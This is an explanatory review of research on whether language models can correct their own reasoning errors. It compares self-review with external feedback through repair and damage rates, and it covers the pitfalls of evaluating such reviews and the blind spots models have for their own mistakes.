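# When self-critique fails and external critique is needed for AI error correction

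## Self-critique, external critique and the arithmetic of correction

Error correction means reviewing a language model's finished answer and revising whatever is wrong. The reviewer can be the same model or something outside it, such as a calculator, a test suite, a person or a second model. Having the model review its own answer is the easiest to set up, but it does not always help.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes transcripts of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, answering school arithmetic questions. After each answer, the researchers told it to review its work and find problems. In one question, Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them will not come. Bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the missing quarter twice, which gave 9 bags and a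 cost of $18. On review, it corrected this to 12 bags and $24. In another question, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, and yogurts cost $5 for four. The first answer, $75, was correct, but on review GPT-3.5 multiplied the daily cost of $2.50 by 15 instead of 30 and changed the answer to $37.50. In a question about sheep, the first answer, 260, was also correct. The review began with an apology for a mistake, then repeated the same steps and reached 260 again.

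### Models, answers and feedback

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict which fragment of a word is likely to come next. It answers a question by producing one fragment after another, usually drawing each at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. An answer produced this way is called a sampled answer.

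Most models now write out intermediate steps before the final answer. This tends to help because each new piece of text depends on what came before, but for the same reason an early mistake can carry through to the end. A reasoning model has been trained further to produce long reasoning of this kind, typically with rewards for correct final answers. This reasoning often includes checks and fresh starts, so the model may have done some reviewing before it gives a first answer.

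Huang and colleagues call it intrinsic self-correction when a model reviews and revises its own answer with no outside information. External feedback is information about the answer from a tool, a test, a person or another model. The author is the model that produced the answer, and the critic is the model that reviews it. In intrinsic self-correction, the same model is both. Some experiments use an oracle label, the known right answer, to tell the model whether it is wrong. This is also external feedback, but of a kind nobody has in practice.

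Su and Su (2026), in *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback*, built a simple source of external feedback, an exact calculator that reads a model's solution. One solution contained the line 50 + 70 + 140 + 240 = 400, but the left side is 500. The calculator returns the faulty line, both values and a request to reconsider that calculation. The model still has to work out the answer to the problem.

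### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

Correction takes several abilities, and a model can have one without the others. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) separates detecting that a solution is wrong, locating the step where it goes wrong, and repairing it. Li tested three older models on 500 of the more complex problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. GPT-3.5 detected 137 of its 168 wrong solutions but repaired only 45. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, detected only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions but repaired 43.

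So Claude 3 Haiku corrected nearly three times as many errors as it detected. This is possible because Li used separate prompts for the two tasks, and a model that reworks the problem may reach the right answer without identifying any mistake. In the gift-bag transcript, for example, GPT-3.5 wrongly identified the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which came from the question, as the error, but still reached the correct answer of $24.

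Li also gave each model the error location it had identified itself. The share of wrong solutions repaired fell from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1% to 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku, so an inaccurate hint may well be worse than none. Li writes that the hint hurt all three models, but in the results table the third, DeepSeek, improves from 5 repairs in 30 to 8.

Another way to separate detecting errors from correcting them is to tell the model when it is wrong. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) told five models only whether their first answer was right, on a multiple-choice test with four options. All five were more accurate than with plain self-review, but the gain ranged from 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to 7.4 for GPT-4o. Lucky guesses have to be subtracted from these corrections, since a model that rules out its first choice and guesses among the other three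 will be right a third of the time. On a yes/no question, knowing that the answer is wrong gives away the right one, so a correction is no evidence that the model can correct its own errors.

In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues identify generating feedback, which means detecting and locating errors, as the bottleneck in self-correction. For some models, repairing the errors also looks like a bottleneck.

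### Four outcomes of a review

If we ignore the stages and look only at whether the answer is right before and after a review, there are four possible outcomes: a wrong answer becomes right, a right answer becomes wrong, a right answer stays right, or a wrong answer stays wrong, perhaps as a different wrong answer. The repair rate, r, is the share of wrong answers that the review makes right, and the damage rate, s, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong.

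Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted all four for a range of models with freely available weights. Two results worth comparing are for Meta's 8B and 70B Llama models, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

| | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K maths | Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stays right | 186 | 2,762 |
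| Right to wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong to right | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong, stays wrong | 708 | 227 |
| Accuracy before review | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Repair rate r | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Damage rate s | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Accuracy after review | 43.0% | 88.2% |

The repair rates are the same. The smaller model damaged right answers more than three times as often as the larger one, and yet it gained 25.5 points where the larger one lost about one. It had few right answers to spoil and a great many wrong ones to fix. (The 17.4% is suspiciously low. Su and Su got 58 right out of 100 from the same model on the same benchmark, so part of the gain probably comes from the second pass making up for a poor first one.)

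A before-and-after score doesn't show how many wrong answers were corrected and how many right ones were spoiled. In one of Su and Su's experiments, a small model began with 124 right answers out of 200. After a plain request to review its answers, it corrected two and spoiled one, for a total of 125. With calculator messages, filtered to leave out sums that the solution did not clearly assert, it corrected one and spoiled none, also for a total of 125. With unfiltered messages, it corrected five and spoiled three, for a total of 126.

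Totals from older papers can be even less informative. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that self-correction lowered accuracy. In one of their tests, GPT-4's right answers on GSM8K fell from 191 out of 200 to 183. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that only nine answers were wrong to begin with. The review must therefore have spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers, and it could have fixed anywhere from none to all nine of the wrong ones.

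### When a review raises accuracy

Take N questions, and let a be the share that the author gets right. Of the aN right answers the review damages a share s, which leaves a(1 − s)N. Of the (1 − a)N wrong answers it repairs a share r. Accuracy after the review is therefore

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

Subtracting the original accuracy a leaves a change of (1 − a)r − a·s, so review helps only when (1 − a)r exceeds a·s, or equivalently when r/s exceeds a/(1 − a). Reitich calls this an exact accounting identity. It holds for any set of questions on which somebody has counted the four outcomes, however the model produced its answers, but the same rates may not hold for the next set.

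Suppose a critic corrects 20% of wrong answers and makes 4% of right answers wrong. If an author gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, the critic corrects 80 of the 400 errors and introduces 24 new ones, so accuracy rises from 60% to 65.6%. If the author gets 950 right, the same critic corrects only 10 of the 50 errors and introduces 38, so accuracy falls from 95% to 92.2%.

| Author's accuracy | r must be more than | Damage rate must stay below, if the critic repairs 35% of errors | Damage rate must stay below, if it repairs every error |
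|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 × s | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| 0.75 | 3 × s | 11.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.90 | 9 × s | 3.9% | 11.1% |
| 0.95 | 19 × s | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 99 × s | 0.35% | 1.0% |

If a model is right 95% of the time, a critic that makes more than one in 19 of the model's correct answers wrong lowers overall accuracy, even if it fixes every error.

Repeated review does not solve this. Accuracy stops changing when it reaches r/(r + s), which is 83% for the imaginary critic. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the two rates stay constant, repeated reviews bring accuracy to that figure from any starting point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − r − s, here 0.76. The 60% author rises to 65.6% and then 69.9%, while the 95% author falls to 92.2% and then 90.1%. The paper's measurements over five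 rounds closely followed the predicted curves. Constant rates are still an assumption, and the experiments in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* are evidence against it, because they ran up to five passes and those after the first added almost nothing.

The rule also gives equal weight to fixing a bad answer and breaking a good one. Where breaking a good answer is worse than leaving a bad one, as it might be with working software, Zhang multiplies the damage by a weight, and the critic has to be even better. The extra model call adds a further cost.

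### A more accurate author needs a more careful critic

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a cleaner comparison than the two Llama models above, because it reports results for every model on the same GSM8K test. Llama3-8B started at 71.0%, repaired 44.9% of its errors, damaged 8.3% of its right answers and finished at 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo started at 93.6% and damaged only 3.2% of its right answers, but it repaired only 23.9% of its errors and finished at 92.1%. To avoid losing accuracy from that starting point, it needed a repair rate nearly 15 times its damage rate, but its repair rate was only about 7.5 times as high.

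An accurate model can still gain from reviewing itself. In the same experiments, Qwen-Max, an Alibaba model, started at 96.1% accuracy and fixed only 11.5% of its errors. It still gained 0.3 points because it made only 0.1% of its right answers wrong. When a model makes so few errors, preserving right answers matters more than skill at fixing wrong ones.

Neither rate is a fixed property of a model. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 review its answers to logic formulas, where the task is to set each variable to true or false so that the whole formula comes out true. Anyone can check a proposed answer by substitution. Haiku repaired roughly three quarters of its errors there and damaged nothing. On a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions it repaired about a fifth of its errors and damaged well over a third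 of its right answers, which left it half a point worse off. (Stav and colleagues publish each outcome as a share of all questions; these are the same figures converted to r and s.)

The wording of the prompt also matters. Llama3-8B's seven-point gain came from simply asking the question again. When the 2024 experiments used a prompt that pushed the model to find errors, its repair rate rose slightly to 47.9%, but its damage rate rose sharply to 22.3%. With those rates, the formula gives a loss of about two points.

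Much newer models show the same split. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, asked 13 of them to choose between designs for a computer system using a simulator with a planted flaw, and then to review their choice. Over 174 attempts, the review led GPT-5.6 Sol to correct 31 choices and make 10 new errors. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 17 and 15. This is not quite intrinsic self-correction, because during the review the models could open files they had skipped the first time. GPT-5.6 Sol read the faulty code in 4% of first turns and in 80% of conversations overall, so some of its improvement may come from reading the code rather than from reconsidering its choice.

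### What an outsider might add

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) compares self-critique with external critique in a small pilot. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google model, answered 100 olympiad maths problems and got 52 right. A critic then accepted or rejected each answer, and Gemini revised each rejected answer once. When Gemini was its own critic, the process corrected nine wrong answers and spoiled three right ones, for a total of 58 right. When the critic was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the process corrected 12 and spoiled none, for a total of 64. One hundred problems are too few to show that the external critic produces better final scores. The critics differed much more clearly in how often they rejected right answers. Gemini rejected 18 of its own 52 right answers, while gpt-oss-20b rejected only one of them.

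An external critic can repeat the author model's error even when it can solve the problem correctly on its own. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) gives an example that comes down to counting the primes up to 31, of which there are 11. Llama-3.1-8B, the author model, listed them only up to 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 when working alone. When it was given Llama's solution to critique, it wrote down the correct limit of 31 but copied the list that stopped at 29 and answered 10.

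The philosopher of science Helen Longino proposed four conditions for effective criticism within a community: recognised venues, uptake of criticism, shared standards, and tempered equality of intellectual authority. She was writing about human inquirers, but her conditions can also be used to ask what critique between models would need to provide.

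## Testing whether a model can correct itself

A review raises accuracy only if its repair rate is high enough compared with its damage rate. Both rates can be measured by running the review on questions with known answers. Such tests can easily make self-correction look better than it is, and a survey by Kamoi and colleagues found that many published successes came from tests that did. They also found papers confusing whether a model can improve on its own best answer with whether the whole procedure beats other uses of the same computing time. A method that starts from poor answers and ends with decent ones, for instance, can beat those alternatives without showing that the model can improve on its best answer.

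### Keeping the answer key out of the review

RCI and Reflexion, two influential methods from 2023, used the answer key during the review. A program compared each answer with the key and let the model try again only if the answer was wrong. The model therefore had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one, so the damage rate had to be zero, and a lucky guess on a retry counted as a repair.

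Huang and colleagues tested this kind of review with the answer key and then without it. The model answered a question, was asked to review its answer for problems, and then answered again with its review in the prompt, for up to two rounds. They tested GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 maths problems in the GSM8K test set and on 1,221 questions from CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They tested GPT-4 on 200 questions from each. They also tested both models on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, in this case from memory.

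| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Two rounds, with the key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

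With the key, every score went up. Without it, every score was lower after two rounds than at the start.

GPT-3.5's 89.7% on CommonSenseQA is only 1.8 points higher than it would be if the model's corrections were random guesses. Each question has five options, so after a wrong first answer, a program that crossed out each rejected option and picked at random from the rest would find the right one within two tries half the time. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%.

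Without the key, accuracy fell to 38.1%, so GPT-3.5 must have changed at least half of its right answers to wrong ones in a single round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them.

That request presupposes that there are problems. Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral wordings with GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2. When asked only to verify its answer and explain, GPT-4 Turbo went from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K, a difference of one question in 200. Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 41.5% over two rounds with that wording, and to 36.5% with a prompt stating that the answer could be either correct or incorrect. The leading prompt was therefore part of the problem, at least for GPT-4 Turbo, but a neutral one produced no gains either.

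All of these models and their scores are long out of date. But self-correction raised the scores when the program had the answer key and lowered them when it didn't, which is still the best reason to ask of any reported gain how the program determined when to stop.

### Giving the first answer a fair chance

Self-Refine, another 2023 method, included a task in which the model had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not make clear that every word had to appear, but the review prompt directed the model to identify missing words. Review raised coverage, the share of the given words used, from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a later version of GPT-3.5, coverage rose less, from 53.0% to 61.1%. They then added a sentence to the first prompt instructing the model to include all of the words. Coverage was 81.8% without review and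 fell to 75.1% after the Self-Refine review.

Kamoi and colleagues list other cases. In some Self-Refine tasks, the first prompt contained worked examples with the wrong labels, while the review prompt gave proper instructions. Several studies of harmful text had a model clean up its answers without first telling it to keep them harmless. If the reviewer has a search engine, the model writing the first answer should have one too, because searching before answering might have prevented the error. Running code is a fair exception, since there is no program to run until the model has written one.

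A gain can also come from tidier formatting. If the scoring program looks for the final answer in a box and the model writes the right number without one, the program marks it wrong. If the model then repeats the number in a box on review, the program counts this as a correction. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) splits the change in accuracy exactly into one part due to content and two parts due to format. The format parts accounted for most of the apparent effect in models of up to 12 billion parameters and, provisionally, in one much larger model. The paper also repeated a published procedure word for word and did not get the published gain. Formatting may explain why Llama-3.1-8B started at an oddly low 17.4% in Zhang's experiments, although nothing published settles this.

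### Comparing the review with a vote

One round of self-correction takes three calls to the model, one each to answer, critique and revise. The same number of calls could instead generate three separate answers and take a majority vote, a method called self-consistency. If voting does better, there is no reason to use self-correction.

Huang and colleagues made this comparison for debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and then answer again. They used three copies of GPT-3.5 and the full GSM8K test set.

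| Answers generated per question | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | |
| 3 | 82.5% | |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds) |

Debate earned its reputation by scoring more than six points higher than a single answer, but it scores five points lower than a vote over nine answers. The second round of debate added three more answers without improving accuracy, while the vote became more accurate with each added batch of answers.

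The table's results are also unfavorable to self-review. On the same test, a slightly later version of GPT-3.5 went from 75.9% to 75.1% after a self-review that used three calls. A vote using three calls raised the earlier version's score from 76.7% to 82.5%.

The number of calls is only a rough measure of compute, because a review prompt includes the earlier answer as well as the question, which makes it longer than the prompt for a fresh attempt. If anything, comparing the two at equal numbers of calls favours the review.

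### Finding an error and repairing it

If unaided review fails because the model cannot tell which answers are wrong, pointing to the error should help. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions from Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of task, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects that people swap. For four of the tasks, annotators with no special expertise marked the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly.

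The models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of five, exactly located the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of cases. GPT-3.5 did so in 14.8%. Asking about each step separately gave the models more chances to find a mistake but also to report one in an error-free solution, and their accuracy on error-free solutions dropped.

In the second experiment, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the location of the mistake. The model kept everything before the faulty step, generated up to eight alternatives to that step until one differed from the original, and continued from there to a new answer. As a control, they repeated this from a random step.

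| Task | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% |

Knowing the error's location clearly helps, but the title's phrase "can correct them" overstates the results. Most of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every task, and on some tasks a random restart achieved more than half as much as knowing the location did.

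Restarting from the true location of a mistake can spoil a right answer, because a solution can contain a mistake and still end correctly. In one example, PaLM 2 drops the word "hypochlorite" from its ordering at the fourth step but lists all four words correctly at the end. Restarting from the fourth step could replace that right answer with a wrong one. Tyen and colleagues calculate the effect of this procedure on the swapped-objects task, given perfect information about where each mistake was. If the model had started at 50% accuracy, the procedure would have raised it to 68.6%, but if it had started at 99%, the procedure would have lowered it to 92.8%.

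The finding about location only partly holds for newer reasoning models. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave such models the same error-finding test. OpenAI's o3 found the first error in 88.7% of the bracket problems, 91.0% of the arithmetic and 82.7% of the logical deductions. GPT-4's best scores in the original study were 44.3%, 44.0% and 67.7%. The 2026 paper instead compares o3 with GPT-4's scores when it judged a whole solution at once, which were 17.1%, 44.0% and 40.7%. On swapped objects, o3 scored 92.0%, but GPT-4 had already reached 90.7% when it reasoned about each step. Word sorting is still fairly hard for o3, which scored 64.3%.

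The solutions in this test all came from PaLM 2, so o3 was marking an older model's work rather than its own. The main experiment by von Recum and colleagues is closer to self-correction. They took 600 competition maths problems that nine open reasoning models could all solve, cut each model's reasoning off partway, and inserted something such as a false mathematical fact or a wrong step. They then had the model continue eight times from each cut. In most conditions, the models still solved nearly all the problems in at least five of the eight continuations, often after writing something like "wait" or "let me check". They had more trouble recovering when the insertion came early, and some kinds of noise lengthened the reasoning by more than 200%.

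Reasoning models can reject a planted error while they work. But a planted error in a problem the model can solve is an easy case, because the model would not have written that step itself. The errors that reach a model's final answer are the ones its own checking missed.

Locating an error is also hard because it often shows up some way after the model makes it. Suppose a solution misreads a sentence early on in a way that sounds reasonable, and five lines later it arrives at a negative number of apples. A checker that reads forward and stops at the first suspicious line will flag the negative number instead of the misreading. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two checks for each step: whether it follows from the question and the steps before it, and whether it supports the next step. A step that passes the first check but fails the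 second reveals a problem that reading forward misses. The paper proves that no method using the first check alone can find the earliest such problem in every solution. Even with both checks, the method finds only where the problem becomes visible, and it must then compare the earlier steps to work out which one caused it.

### Tasks where self-review helps

Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no earlier study had shown a prompted model correcting itself under fair conditions on general tasks. They made an exception for tasks in which checking is much easier than answering. One is the Game of 24, where it is hard to find a way to combine four numbers to make 24 but easy to check the arithmetic. Another is naming politicians born in New York, because the model can check each person's birthplace separately. They also found that correction works when the model gets reliable outside feedback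 or has been trained on large amounts of data made for the purpose.

A more recent survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), compares published results for unaided review with results for outside or stronger feedback across arithmetic, common sense, planning and code. The unaided results are mixed and often negative, while outside feedback improved on the starting score in every comparison. Unaided review produced one modest gain in Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, but a sound verifier did better.

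Stav and colleagues got much more favorable results in 2026, when they ran five models on seven sets of tasks. The average score rose in 31 of the 35 combinations, and 19 of those gains were statistically significant. The largest gains were on the true-or-false logic formulas (satisfiability), where Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large from 34.6% to 65.0%. The smallest gains on ordinary questions include Gemini's rise from 34.2% to 35.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

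Stav and colleagues publish all four outcomes of each review, which makes it possible to apply the accuracy rule. The last column below gives the damage rate at which the repairs would have been cancelled out. (Gemini is Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the first two tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the third.)

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
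| Haiku 4.5, satisfiability | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 24% |
| Haiku 4.5, hard multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% | 36% |
| Haiku 4.5, expert questions | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% | 100% |
| Gemini, satisfiability | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| Gemini, hard multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemini, expert questions | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% | 31% |

The satisfiability results are what successful self-correction ought to look like. Both models fixed most of their errors and broke nothing.

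On the expert questions, by contrast, Haiku's score rose even though it changed more than three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones, because it had so few right answers to lose. At the rates at which it spoiled right answers and corrected wrong ones, review would lower the score of any model that started above about 14%. The gain is weak evidence that Haiku found its mistakes, since swapping one poorly informed choice for another could produce much the same result. Gemini's percentages work out to 17 answers corrected and 15 spoiled among 161 questions, a net gain of only two.

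The comparison is also uneven for the hard multiple-choice questions and their open-ended counterparts, which come from a collection called BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The first prompt told the model that it was a "precise" answering engine and asked for a letter or a short answer. The revision prompt added that it could think step by step. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompt gave away nothing new about the task, but permission to reason is an advantage in itself. On the open-ended questions, four of the models gained between 3.2 and 11.7 points, while Gemini, which reasons before answering anyway, gained 1.4. Part of the improvement probably comes from working through the problem for the first time.

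The same difference makes their most interesting analysis harder to interpret. They had two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, score the 23 kinds of task in the collection for how much reasoning each requires and how easy its answers are to check. Tasks that scored higher on either measure tended to gain more (rank correlations of 0.54 for reasoning and 0.65 for ease of checking). Logic puzzles about who lives in which house gained 16.2 points on average, while film recommendations lost 4.3 and sports questions lost 2.5. The correlation with ease of checking fits the rest of this literature, but the correlation with reasoning is what one would expect if the first prompt had discouraged reasoning.

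They also ran no comparison with voting at equal compute, and say they left self-consistency for later work. For the questions with short answers, it is therefore unclear whether voting would have done as well with the same two or three calls. Voting is a poor baseline for satisfiability, since many different assignments can make the same formula true. The natural baseline there is a few lines of code that substitute the values and prompt the model to try again if a clause fails.

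Stav and colleagues suggest that a model changing nearly all its answers on review is a warning sign. In a word game, the model had to give a one-word clue that pointed a partner to three out of six words. On review, Haiku changed its clue 98.7% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. They interpret this as the model replacing its answer by reflex. The sign is useful, but frequent changes don't always lower the score. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed 85.0% of its clues in the same game, and its score rose from 1.198 to 1.289. The game allows many decent clues, so changing one does less harm than changing the answer to a sum.

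### Whether stronger models repair fewer of their errors

Li proposes that self-correction becomes harder as models get better. DeepSeek answered 94% of the complex GSM8K problems correctly but fixed only 16.7% of its errors. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were less accurate, but each fixed a larger share of its errors. Li attributes this to "error depth", meaning that weaker models make calculation errors that they fix on review, while stronger models make mistakes in setting up the problem and repeat them on review.

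The evidence for this idea is thin. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected five of them, so three more corrections would have roughly matched GPT-3.5's correction rate. GPT-3.5's 95% confidence interval (20% to 34%) lies entirely within DeepSeek's (6% to 35%).

The evidence on depth is even weaker. Li reports that calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek's. The models supplied these labels themselves, and Claude 3 Haiku had rarely recognised its own errors. DeepSeek's three percentages, 44, 33 and 22, match four, three and two out of nine errors, and cannot be shares of 30. Claude 3 Haiku also does not fit the explanation, because it had the highest repair rate of the three models although only 37% of its mistakes were calculation errors.

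Another column of the same results supports Li's claim better. When the models had up to three rounds of checking and solving again, GPT-3.5 repaired 67.9% of its errors, Claude 3 Haiku 60.8% and DeepSeek 20.0%. That gap is too wide to attribute to chance, even with 30 errors. It doesn't show that the weaker models should review themselves, though, because Li used an answer key to select only wrong answers for review and so didn't measure how often review damages correct ones.

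Other studies found mixed results. In 2024 experiments by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen-Max repaired smaller shares of their GSM8K errors than Llama3-8B did. In experiments by Stav and colleagues, Gemini repaired 9% of its errors on open-ended questions, the lowest rate of the five models. It repaired 25% of its errors on multiple-choice questions, about twice the rate of Mistral Large or DeepSeek V3.1, and all of its satisfiability errors.

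Problem difficulty is a simpler explanation for most of this. A problem that a model with 94% accuracy gets wrong is probably hard, and it is still hard on the second attempt. When answers are easy to check, as in satisfiability, a strong model can catch its mistakes even on hard problems. If this is right, a strong model needs a way to check its answers that does not depend on solving the problem again, and more rounds of the same review are unlikely to help much.

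### Asking for a verdict without a revision

A model can also judge its answer without changing it. The judgement is then used to decide which answers to trust and which to hold back or pass on, so a mistaken objection creates some extra work but doesn't replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested how well five small open models make such judgements on multiple-choice questions.

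The model first picked an answer. Phalod then asked it whether that answer was correct, true or false, and took the confidence from the scores the model gave to each word as the next one:

confidence = σ(score for "True" − score for "False")

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Phalod graded the signal by how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 50%.

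On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the best judge of the five, Qwen-7B, reached 88.6%. A measure that needs less compute, the average probability of each word fragment in the chosen answer, reached 55.5%. On TruthfulQA, where the questions invite popular misconceptions, Qwen-7B's verdicts reached only 66.7%. TinyLlama, the smallest model, scored 36.3% there, which means it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. A distilled reasoning model about the size of Qwen-7B did no better than chance on either set, so neither size nor reasoning training guarantees a good judge.

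The comparison that matters in practice is with another free measure, the total probability of the answer, which needs no second call. Suppose a user accepts an error rate of at most 10% and lets the model stay silent on the rest. With its own verdicts, Qwen-7B could answer 46.3% of the science questions, against 33.4% with total probability. On TruthfulQA it could answer 0.3% with its own verdicts and 11.8% with total probability. (Total probability sometimes selects a different answer to begin with, so the two are not judging quite the same thing.)

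Phalod suggests that a model may detect shaky reasoning but miss a fluently written false statement. That is a guess, and the two sets differ in other ways. All five models are small and none wrote out any reasoning before judging, so the numbers will not carry over to current models, but the approach is still worth borrowing. Zhang's gate makes a similar decision about the review itself, choosing after the first answer whether to run a second pass.

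### When self-review is worth trying

Self-review is best suited to tasks where the model can check an answer by a simpler method than the one that produced it, such as substituting values into a formula, comparing a passage with a list of required words, or looking up each name in a list separately. If a program can do the checking, it should. Self-review is worth using when the requirements are explicit but written in ordinary language that no short program can interpret.

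Having a model review its answer can also help when the first answer came with little or no reasoning. Asking for reasoning in the first prompt is the better fix, and if the gain from review disappears once that prompt does so, the review was not correcting anything. There is little reason to expect much from review on expert questions that the model mostly gets wrong, matters of taste, or questions built around a misconception.

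A test needs a few hundred questions of the kind the model will face in use. The answer key should not appear in the prompts or be used to decide when the model stops revising. Someone should also read a sample of the revised answers to see whether the content changed or only the format. Self-correction should beat a majority vote over the same number of model calls or, where voting isn't possible, the best alternative use of those calls that the testers can devise.

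A test of self-correction usually reveals harm before benefit. If a model gets 190 of 200 questions right, its review can spoil 190 answers but fix only ten. Once it has spoiled 11, even fixing all ten errors would not make up for the loss, so the test can stop. When the numbers of fixed and spoiled answers are nearly equal, like Gemini's 17 and 15, the review is changing answers about as randomly as a coin flip would. A model that changes almost every answer deserves a closer look for the same reason, especially on questions with a single right answer.

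A good result for one model is weak evidence about another, so anyone who switches models has to run the test again. In the system-design tests by Hwang and colleagues, the same review clearly helped GPT-5.6 Sol but made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same developer.

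## Why models miss their own errors, and remedies that need no outsider

A model may miss an error when it reviews its own answer because it lacks the knowledge to see it. If it learned a wrong date in training, for example, rereading the date will not help. The missing knowledge has to come from outside the model, such as from a reference work, a test or a better-informed critic. Or the model may have the knowledge but fail to apply it to its own text, in which case a different prompt or different training may be enough.

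### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by showing models the same error in two places. A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, with markers showing which words came from the user and which from the model. In one condition, Tsui put a wrong answer in the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, and let the model continue. In the other, the same words were in the user's message and the model replied to them. In one example, the question asks for 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. The model wrote nothing more when the 3 was in its own turn, but replied that the answer was 2 when the 3 was in the user's message.

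A model that corrects the error in the user's message must have the knowledge to do so. Tsui's blind spot is the share of this ability that disappears when the error is in the model's own turn:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases where the model's final answer is right. A blind spot of 0 means that where the error appears makes no difference, and 1 means that the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. Tsui tested 14 open non-reasoning models on three sets of questions.

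| Average accuracy | Error in the model's turn | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 school maths problems with planted errors | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| 448 harder maths problems with errors from real model solutions | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. Two closed Anthropic models also had blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Missing knowledge cannot explain a failure to correct 1 + 1 = 3, so at least some of the problem is that models don't use what they know.

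The experiment doesn't quite measure self-review, though. When the error was in the model's turn, nobody asked the model to check anything, and models usually stop after a finished answer. When the error was in the user's message, the model had to reply. Tsui acknowledges that this design changes both the speaker and the position in the conversation at the same time.

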